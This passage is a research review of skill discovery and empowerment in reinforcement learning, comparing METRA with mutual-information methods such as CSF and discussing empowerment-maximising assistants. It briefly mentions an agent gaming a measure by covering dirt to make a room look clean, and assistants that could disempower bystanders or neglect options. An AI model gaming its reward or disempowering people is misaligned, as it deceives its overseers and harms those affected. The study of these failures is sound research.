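Training alternates between the policy and the network φ. The policy learns from the reward by soft actor-critic, and φ learns to increase the same reward minus a penalty for steps longer than 1. The algorithm raises the penalty's weight, λ, when steps are too long.

Because z has only a few dimensions, φ can't represent everything about the state, and it tends to keep whatever takes the agent longest to change. With two dimensions, it learned the robot's horizontal position on both Ant and Humanoid, even though the input for Humanoid was images. Park and colleagues proved a simplified version of this tendency. Under several assumptions, a linear form of METRA finds the directions in which the states are most spread out in time, much as principal component analysis does for ordinary data.

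They compared METRA with 11 other methods, grouped by purpose, in five environments. In Ant and Half Cheetah, the agent received numerical states. In Quadruped, another version of Humanoid, and a kitchen with a robot arm, it received only 64-by-64 images. Quadruped and Humanoid had coloured floors so that the agent could tell where it was. To measure coverage, they sampled 48 skills and counted the one-unit squares that the robot entered. Half Cheetah moves along a line, so they counted one-unit intervals instead. In the kitchen, they counted how many of six tasks the skills happened to complete.

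METRA had the best coverage in most of these environments, averaged over eight runs. It was also the only method in the comparison that learned to move Quadruped and Humanoid around from images, which DIAYN, CIC and LSD failed to do. On five later tasks, a controller that chose among learned skills did best, or close to best, when it used METRA's.

More surprisingly, METRA also covered more ground than pure exploration methods in most environments. These methods have no discriminator and seek out unfamiliar states, so neither the ceiling nor pessimistic exploration affects them. Park and colleagues counted every square visited during training, which favours methods that explore widely without learning repeatable skills. On Ant, the exploration methods kept finding new combinations of joint angles and positions without travelling far.

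Counting the squares of floor a robot visits favors METRA, because its φ tends to learn horizontal position. A robot that had mastered many unusual movements in one place would score badly. The results show that METRA is good at making robots travel, but they don't show that it covers all reachable states.

Park and colleagues list other limits. Distance in φ is the same in both directions, so if a robot can fall off a ledge in two steps but needs fifty to climb back, the two places can be at most two units apart. The simplified objective also favours skills that move in a straight line through φ. They did not test METRA on Atari games or in environments that the agent can only partly observe.

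### The reply: METRA as mutual information

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), including Eysenbach of the DIAYN paper, questioned whether METRA really does without mutual information. They analyse METRA's two networks separately in *Can a MISL Fly?*, where MISL stands for mutual information skill learning.

#### Training φ

They compare the way METRA trains φ with a contrastive lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions. With Δφ now standing for the change in a single step, φ(s′) − φ(s), the bound is

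I(S,S′;Z) ≥ E[Δφ · z] − E[log E_z′ exp(Δφ · z′)]

where z′ is a skill drawn at random. As in CIC's contrastive training, the first term matches each transition to its own skill and the second keeps it apart from the others.

METRA has the same first term but limits step length instead of using the second term. Zheng and colleagues show that the limit and the second term are close for short steps. When skills are unit vectors in d dimensions, the second term, log E exp(Δφ · z′), is approximately ‖Δφ‖²/(2d), so it also penalises long steps. With two dimensions, the predicted factor 1/(2d) is 0.25, and they measured 0.23 on a trained Ant.

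The argument treats METRA's constraint as a limit on the average squared step rather than on each step. On the trained Ant, individual steps varied, but the average was 0.988, close to the predicted value of 1. The published METRA algorithm is stricter. It caps the credit φ gets for each short step at 0.001 before weighting, which prevents short steps from making up for long ones. Zheng and colleagues leave out this cap because it is small, so the mathematical match is looser than it looks.

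Their experiment is stronger evidence. They replaced METRA's way of training φ with the contrastive bound and changed nothing else, and coverage on Ant was just as good. At least on this robot, METRA did not need its constraint on temporal distance.

#### Training the policy

METRA departs from mutual information in how it trains the policy. VIC, DIAYN and DADS train the policy and the discriminator on the same kind of bound, whereas METRA rewards the policy with only the first term, Δφ · z. Zheng and colleagues call the omitted part the anti-exploration term because they found that it discourages exploration.

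The term depends on the length of a step in φ, not on whether a state is new. The table compares, in nats, METRA's reward with the reward that the whole bound would give for a step that points exactly along a two-dimensional skill vector of length 1.

| Length of the step in φ | METRA's reward | Reward from the whole bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.58 |

Each doubling of the step doubles METRA's reward but adds only about 0.4 to the other reward. With continuous skills, the other reward has no fixed ceiling, but going further soon adds little to it.

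LSD had already dropped a term with the same effect, −½‖Δφ‖², from the VIC reward. Park and colleagues saw the term as part of the problem with mutual information, but Zheng and colleagues keep mutual information as the framework and treat dropping the term as a correction to the policy's reward.

They give the correction a theoretical interpretation. Up to several approximations, METRA's policy maximises a lower bound on

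I(S,S′;Z) − I(S,S′;Δφ)

This is a form of information bottleneck, an objective that keeps information about one thing and discards the rest. The agent should make its transitions informative about the skill while passing as little other information as possible through φ. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that encouraging exploration by reducing the variety of Δφ seems counterintuitive. They conclude that maximising mutual information alone "may be insufficient" for learning diverse skills.

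### Contrastive successor features

Zheng and colleagues used this analysis to build a simpler method, contrastive successor features (CSF). It trains φ on the contrastive bound, with an extra weight of 5 on the second term, and rewards the policy with Δφ · z, as METRA does. CSF predicts the total future change in φ as a vector, instead of predicting the total future reward as one number. The policy then picks actions for which the predicted vector points along z. CSF removes three settings by no longer adjusting λ, and adds one.

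The tests covered METRA's five environments and Robobin, in which a robot arm moves objects, with ten runs of each method. CSF matched the best earlier coverage in four of the six, did much better than METRA on Robobin and did worse on Quadruped. When the agent had to reach goals without further training, CSF was ahead on Ant and behind on Quadruped, Humanoid and the kitchen. Overall, CSF and METRA performed about equally well, and both usually did better than DIAYN.

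Further tests on Ant changed one part of CSF at a time. In one, the researchers restored the anti-exploration term to the policy's reward, so that CSF maximised the mutual information bound in the usual way, with the same φ and the same kind of policy. CSF then failed to discover skills. This is the most direct evidence in the dispute that a poor discriminator is not the whole problem, because the test changed only a term in the objective.

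Another test changed how CSF scores the match between a transition and a skill. The bound holds for any scoring function, so if mutual information explained the results, we might expect several choices to work. Zheng and colleagues tried a single network that took in both states, and two formulas based on the distance between φ(s) and φ(s′). All three performed very badly. Only the product Δφ · z worked. It makes the reward proportional to movement through a learned space, which is the feature that LSD and METRA had introduced.

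CSF also needed the extra weight on the second term. Coverage was good with weights of 2, 5 and 10 but worse with 1, which gives the ordinary bound. A larger weight still gives a valid but looser lower bound on mutual information, so the tighter bound was not the better objective for training φ. Both methods were sensitive to the number of dimensions in the skill vector, CSF more than METRA.

### What the two sides have shown

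Park and colleagues have shown that rewarding displacement makes simulated robots travel, even when their only input is images, and that DIAYN's reward alone does not. They have not shown that the Wasserstein measure is the reason. Zheng and colleagues trained φ without that measure, and performance on Ant did not drop.

Zheng and colleagues have shown that a mutual information bound can produce a good φ. Their claim that CSF stays within mutual information skill learning is weaker for the policy, which works only when its reward leaves out part of the bound. METRA and CSF reward the policy by the same formula, and neither rewards it for being recognised by a discriminator. In practice, both sides now accept that maximising mutual information in the usual way does not give enough coverage on these robots. They disagree about whether to call the remedy a different objective or a modified one.

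*Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* still divides the field into methods based on mutual information and methods that maximise distance. It attributes the limited coverage of the mutual-information methods to the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* describes METRA as based on temporal distance but also reports Zheng and colleagues' interpretation, without choosing between them.

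None of these experiments measured the reward for entering a new state, so they do not show how much pessimistic exploration adds to the problem. A 2026 analysis, discussed in the next section, computes the objectives exactly, so it does not depend on what a discriminator has learned.

The robots also move mostly over open ground, where the obstacle to coverage is learning to walk rather than finding a door. Zheng and colleagues tried METRA and CSF in MiniHack, a game-like grid world, on a level with five rooms joined by doors and corridors, and neither method performed reliably. The level differs from the robot tests in several ways that could explain this, including discrete rather than continuous actions, a layout that changes between episodes and a limited view. But it resembles the mazes and grid worlds where researchers first noticed the exploration problem, and rewarding distance did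 not solve that problem on this level.

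## 2016 to 2026: what the failure shows about learned measures of empowerment

The average skill reward is also an estimate of empowerment. An agent can use such an estimate to decide where to go, and an assistant can use one to decide how to help a person. Both uses require the estimate to be right about situations that nobody has practised yet, where a discriminator's estimate tends to be too low. Better discriminators would reduce that error but would not fix every problem, since a 2026 analysis proves that an agent can skip an informative action even when it maximises empowerment exactly.

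### Control now and control after learning

Gregor and colleagues designed VIC partly for agents that look for the state with the most options. They wrote that such an agent should head for the states where it expects to have the most control after learning, rather than those where its present abilities give it the most control. They excluded options the agent could never learn to use, since these are useless to it.

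The average skill reward measures present control, because it depends on the current skills and the current discriminator. One of VIC's own experiments shows this. The agent moved around a 6-by-6 grid with three blocks it could push, and each run lasted 15 actions. Its estimated empowerment rose as it learned to move to different cells, then rose again when it learned to push the blocks, reaching 7.1 nats, or about 1,200 end states. The grid offered the same possibilities throughout, but the estimate left out the blocks early in training.

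The next table shows why a low empowerment estimate is hard to interpret. The values, in bits, are for an agent with four skills in a room with either no exits or four doors, and a discriminator that assigns equal probability to each skill where it has no data.

| Situation | Estimate | Mutual information of the current skills | Most that four skills could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end where every skill stops in the same cell | 0 | 0 | 0 |
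| Four doors, but no skill has learned to use them | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Each skill uses its own door, but the discriminator has no data | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Each skill uses its own door, after training | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An agent that compares estimates can't tell a dead end from a room where it could soon have four options. DISDAIN's bonus doesn't help once the discriminators have learned that the current skills overlap, even if the agent could learn better skills there.

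After enough practice, the estimate can be accurate. In another VIC experiment, the agent saw two handwritten digits and could raise or lower either one. It could therefore reach 100 pairs of digits, and the learned estimate was 4.6 nats, or 99.5 states. But the agent needs the estimate most when it compares places where it has practised with places where it hasn't.

### Committing to actions in advance

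Some estimates of empowerment are too low because of what counts as an option. Klyubin and colleagues use fixed action sequences, called open-loop options, while VIC uses reactive policies, called closed-loop options.

The gap between open-loop and closed-loop options widens in larger noisy environments. In a four-room grid 9 cells wide, open-loop options gave control over the equivalent of 2.4 states and closed-loop options 8.4. The figures were 3.3 and 19.0 in a four-room grid 15 cells wide, compared with the 4.7 and 45.9 given earlier for a grid 25 cells wide. On an open grid 10 cells wide, doubling the open-loop agent's sequences from 10 to 20 actions raised its figure only from 3.7 to 4.1.

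Gregor and colleagues also built a "dangerous" grid world where the open-loop measure ranks places in the wrong order. A narrow corridor leads to an open square with cells arranged like a chessboard. Only left and right are safe on cells of one colour, and only up and down on cells of the other. Any other action sends the agent to a corner where it is stuck for a long time. Safe moves sometimes fail and leave the agent where it was.

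An agent that observes its position can cross the square safely, but one that commits to a sequence of actions soon loses track of the colour it is on. If each move works 90% of the time and this second agent alternates between sideways and vertical moves, a single failure makes its next action unsafe. It therefore gets through 20 actions only if the first 19 all work, which has a probability of about 14%.

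Gregor and colleagues calculated open-loop empowerment exactly for sequences of one to six actions. It was low inside the square and fell as the sequences got longer, so an agent that maximised it would stay in the corridor. The calculation did not use a discriminator, so more training data would not have changed the result. With closed-loop options, by contrast, the number of places the agent can reach in the square grows quadratically with the option's length.

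### Kwon's analysis of implicit VIC

Implicit VIC uses closed-loop behaviour, but Kwon found that its reward leaves out part of the mutual information in environments with randomness. Because the skill is the whole trajectory, its mutual information with the final state s_f has one part for the agent's actions and another for the environment's responses. The reward contains only the part for actions. The missing part is

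b = Σ log [ p(sₜ₊₁ | τₜ, aₜ, s_f) / p(sₜ₊₁ | τₜ, aₜ) ]

where τₜ is the history up to step t. Each term compares the probability of the next state when the ending is known with its probability when it is not. In a deterministic environment both are 1, so nothing is missing.

Suppose each action works 80% of the time, and the agent reaches a certain room only if ten actions in a row work. If the agent ends in that room, every action must have worked, so the reward leaves out log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits, per step and 3.2 bits over the whole trajectory. For a room two steps away, it leaves out only 0.64 bits, so the reward favours nearby rooms.

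Kwon tested this on a 15-by-15 grid with 35 rooms and random movement. Implicit VIC failed to reach the far rooms, while a corrected version reached all of them. In deterministic worlds, both versions came close to the best possible result.

The corrections add learned models of the environment's responses. One correction requires the number of states in advance, and the other approximates the responses with a mixture of bell curves. With either correction, the estimate is no longer a lower bound, because errors in the models can raise or lower it. Kwon proved a limit on how large the total error can be for each.

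Whether the omission counts as a bias depends on what the measure is for. Because the trajectory includes the states, the mutual information that Kwon restores equals the entropy of the final state. Kwon also used this entropy to score the experiments. Suppose a room has a single button that sends the agent to one of four other rooms with equal probability. The entropy of the final state is 2 bits, as if the agent had four options. But the agent has no choice to make, so its empowerment is 0 under Klyubin and colleagues' definition, and the original implicit reward is also 0. Kwon's correction gets the agent to distant rooms, but it also counts some random variation in where the agent ends up as control.

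### When the lower bound holds

The variational lower bound holds for any discriminator, however poor, as long as the rewards are averaged over labels and states that the current skills produce. To measure a set of skills from a given state, an algorithm has to run those skills from that state with randomly drawn labels and average the rewards, using a discriminator that was not trained on the same runs.

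Without fresh runs, the estimate of mutual information can be too high. Suppose four skills wander at random through a large room, so their true mutual information is 0. Each runs once, and they happen to end in four different cells. A discriminator that memorises these runs gives every correct label a probability of 1, and the average reward on them is 2 bits. Over many fresh runs, the average would be 0 or less. Runs stored from earlier training can also make the estimate wrong, because they come from skills that have since changed.

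Even with fresh runs, the bound holds only on average, so an estimate from a small sample can exceed it by chance. An agent that picks the highest of many noisy estimates will often pick one that is high by chance.

Estimating empowerment from a fixed dataset is harder still, because nobody can run the skills. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) adapted four existing kinds of estimator to this setting. One was a version of DADS that invents skill labels for the recorded data. In a maze for a four-legged robot, its estimate was close to the maximum (log K for K skills) almost everywhere, so it could not distinguish junctions from dead ends. Another estimator, based on a different bound, gave virtually unbounded estimates. Garg and colleagues explain that fresh data normally corrects errors in the learned models,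 but a fixed dataset can't.

Their own method comes closer to measuring control after learning. It trains 50 skills to maximise empowerment, using only recorded transitions, and predicts which states each skill would visit. Because it improves the skills before measuring them, it is meant to measure potential rather than effective empowerment. The skills' actions include some random noise. Without it, the skills would reach the reward ceiling as soon as their paths no longer met, however close together those paths were.

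In the robot maze, the resulting estimates were highest at two junctions and low in dead ends. In a maze with random teleporters, they dropped at the entrances, where the agent loses control over its next position. These checks are qualitative because nobody can compute the true value over all policies in such environments. They also cover places represented in the data. A method that learns from recorded transitions has no evidence about a room that doesn't appear in them.

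Garg and colleagues then used the frozen estimate to guide exploration in new tasks. Each action earned a bonus based on the highest estimate anywhere along its trajectory, before or after the action. They did not simply add the estimate to the reward because the agent might then stay in a state with high empowerment. The bonus improved on the basic agent in five of nine combinations of task and dataset and did no harm in the others. The estimates therefore contained useful information, though better exploration doesn't show that they were accurate.

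### How this differs from Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The usual explanation is that optimisation finds the cases where the measure is too high. For example, an agent that gets points for a clean-looking room may learn to cover the dirt.

Pessimistic exploration involves the opposite error, an estimate that is too low in unfamiliar states. The agent's skills may be as distinct as the discriminator's output suggests and still leave out most of what the agent could do.

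Experience also corrects overestimates more easily than underestimates. Suppose an agent's current room offers 2 bits of control. If the agent wrongly expects 5 bits in the next room, it goes there, finds only 1 and can return. If it wrongly expects 0 bits in a room that offers 4, it never goes, and its estimate stays wrong. The overestimate is corrected only because the discriminator keeps training on new visits, unlike a fixed measure such as the one for clean-looking rooms.

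A lower bound seems to offer some protection against Goodhart's law, because a state with a high estimate offers at least that much control. But a state with a low estimate may offer much more than its estimate. If the estimates are 2 bits for one state and 0 for another, both bounds can be correct even though the second state offers 4 bits. Strouse and colleagues make a related point about training, noting that the skill reward doesn't account for how loose the bound is.

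In practice, a discriminator can also make the opposite error and reward one skill too much for reaching a new state, because its predictions can be overconfident far from its training data.

### Skipping informative actions without any estimation error

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* calculates which policies exactly maximise each objective, so its results don't depend on a discriminator. It counts one policy as exploring better than another if the data from the first could be used to simulate the data from the second, whatever the unknown facts about the environment are, but not the reverse.

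#### The alarm

The main example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action permanently sets one of two modes. If the agent inspects, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display switches off. If the agent plays, it doesn't learn this, but the display stays on. The agent can then choose which of two digits appears, and the machine adds a random colour. In both modes, the agent can observe whether the alarm is ringing.

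Inspecting is the better choice by this standard. The display follows a known rule, so an agent that inspected can use random numbers to simulate what it would have seen while playing. An agent that played can't reconstruct the answer it skipped. The alarm may still ring later, however long it has been silent, so the agent can't guarantee doing better than a coin flip.

Playing gives the agent more empowerment than inspecting. After the first action, the agent's readings alternate between the display and the alarm. In play mode, its choice of digit gives it 1 bit of control over each display reading. It has no control over the alarm, or over the display once the display is off. Playing therefore averages half a bit of empowerment per step in the long run, compared with 0 for inspecting. Every policy that maximises either this average or a discounted total skips inspection.

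For an agent whose only goal is control, not inspecting is the right choice, because inspecting would not give it any control. Gregor and colleagues had written that the aim of empowerment is to control the environment, not to understand it. The alarm case is therefore a problem for anyone who uses empowerment to make an agent gather information. It differs from the failure they noticed in VIC, where new states might have brought more control.

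#### DIAYN and state entropy

The DIAYN example has five states, three actions and two equally likely skills. The action "read" leads to one of two states, depending on an unknown bit. The other two actions each lead to a labelled state of their own, regardless of the bit. Once the agent leaves the start, it stays where it is.

DIAYN's objective is highest when the final state always identifies the skill and later actions are random. If both skills read the bit, they end in the same state, and the mutual information between skill and final state is 0. It is 1 bit if the skills go to different labelled states, or if one reads the bit and the other goes to a labelled state. An optimal set therefore has at most one skill that reads the bit, so the agent reads it with probability at most ½.

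The objective allows reading but gives no extra reward for it. Adding more skills would force some reading without making it common. With three skills and three reachable end states, achieving the maximum of log 3 requires each skill to reach a different end state, so exactly one skill would read and the probability of reading would be ⅓.

Maximising the entropy of visited states can be worse. This is the aim of State Marginal Matching when its target is uniform. In a three-state example, a "test" action leads to one of two states depending on an unknown bit, while a "random" action leads to either with equal probability. For either value of the bit, testing always leads to the same state, so the random action spreads visits more evenly. With a discount of 0.9, the entropy is about 1.37 bits for the random action and 0.47 for the test. Every optimal policy therefore chooses the random action,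 which reveals nothing about the bit.

#### What these results cover

A perfect discriminator would not change any of these outcomes. The paper also finds objectives that do better, such as rewards for reducing uncertainty about the unknown facts. These rewards favour inspecting the alarm whenever later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

The results concern exact optimisation in small environments built for the purpose, so they do not show what DIAYN's learned discriminator or training algorithm would find. A real agent might also try the informative action during training and learn from it, even if its final policy avoids it. The empowerment result covers only action sequences fixed in advance and judged by the last reading, so it does not show what VIC's closed-loop options would favour.

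### Assistants that maximise human empowerment

Several researchers have applied empowerment to people. An assistant that does not know what a person wants can still try to increase what the person is able to do. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) added an estimate of human empowerment to an assistant's reward. In a grid world, blocks trapped a simulated person, and the assistant could move the blocks but did not know the person's goal.

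In this small world, the assistant could estimate empowerment by simulating 1,000 trajectories and counting the distinct outcomes. When the person started in the centre, they reached the goal in every trial with this method, but in only 50% of trials when the assistant tried to infer which of all the squares was the goal. When the assistant had only two candidate goals, including the right one, inference was as reliable as the empowerment method and faster.

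Counting was too slow for work with real people, so Du and colleagues used the variance of the final states in simulated runs. Variance can rank situations wrongly. A person who can reach only −5 and +5 on a line has a variance of 25 and an empowerment of 1 bit, while a person who can reach −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 has a variance of only 2 but an empowerment of 2.3 bits. In the grid world, the variance measure succeeded in 99 of 100 trials for people who started in a corner, and the researchers attribute the one failure to an inaccurate estimate that led the assistant to block the goal. People still landed a simulated spacecraft more often with the assistant's help.

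This measure is not a learned discriminator, so it does not have a discriminator's problem with new states. But it also relies on action sequences fixed in advance, so it could undervalue a situation that a person can handle only by watching and reacting.

#### Effective empowerment

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses a learned estimate of empowerment. Its method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), measures how much the person's current action reveals about later states, given how the person and the assistant behave now. The researchers chose this measure, called effective empowerment, because data from current behaviour can't show what a more skilled person would do, and because they want to help people reach the states they actually seek.

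ESR uses contrastive learning to train two predictions of the future, one that uses the person's action and one that ignores it. The assistant's reward is the difference between them. In Overcooked, a two-player cooking game, ESR scored 91 with simulated people in a cramped kitchen, while an assistant that acted at random scored 69 and AvE scored 5.

The paper also proves that high effective empowerment guarantees the person a minimum average reward across many possible goals. The proof assumes a long horizon, goals spread evenly over all states, and a person who can eventually reach any state. Like the variational bound, the guarantee works in only one direction, so low effective empowerment does not show that a person would do badly.

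#### An estimate that errs upwards

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write predictable text and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. They used a language model to measure how surprising each successive piece of text in existing code is, and ended each training example just before the total passed a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 4 bits and the model gives each piece a probability of 0.9, the assistant learns to write 26 pieces. If the next piece has a probability of only 0.05, it learns to stop at once.

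Ellis and colleagues describe the total surprise as an approximate upper bound on the programmer's empowerment. A model that predicts badly assigns the text higher surprise on average, which raises the total, whereas a bad discriminator lowers the skill reward. When the code is unfamiliar, this assistant is therefore likely to stop early and let the programmer continue, even if there was no decision to make. The programmer then does some unnecessary typing but isn't steered away from anything.

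In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and they accepted a larger share of them.

#### Whose empowerment?

Helping one person can also harm another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) considers a bystander whose actions lead to many different outcomes without an assistant, but to the same outcome once an assistant has learned to empower someone else. It measures the harm as the loss in the bystander's empowerment. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective that combines the present and future power of many people.

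#### Could assistants neglect unfamiliar options?

The main experiments with AvE, ESR and the coding assistant measure how well people perform or which assistant they prefer. They do not test whether a learned estimate is too low in situations outside its training data. Du and colleagues compared their variance measure with the known empowerment of a pendulum, but the variance measure has no training data.

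The idea that the failure in skill discovery could carry over to assistants is therefore only an inference. Suppose a person has never used a workshop because its door is locked. Unlocking the door adds nothing to their effective empowerment while they keep to their usual habits, so an assistant that maximises this quantity has no reason to do it. The person then never tries the workshop, and the estimate never changes. This would happen even with a perfect estimate, because effective empowerment counts only current behaviour.

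Lack of data could make the problem worse or better. ESR has no discriminator that guesses a skill, and its contrastive predictions might be too high or too low in a new situation. People also explore for their own reasons, which would give the assistant data that a skill discovery agent never collects. An estimate that is too low for a bystander could also hide harm. If the bystander's control fell from 2 bits to 0 but the estimate had started at 0.5, the loss would seem to be only half a bit.

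Researchers could test this by leaving some rooms or tools out of the training data, then recording the assistant's estimate when these first become available and again after people have practised with them. If the estimates rose much more for these rooms or tools than for familiar ones, the assistant had undervalued what people could learn to do.
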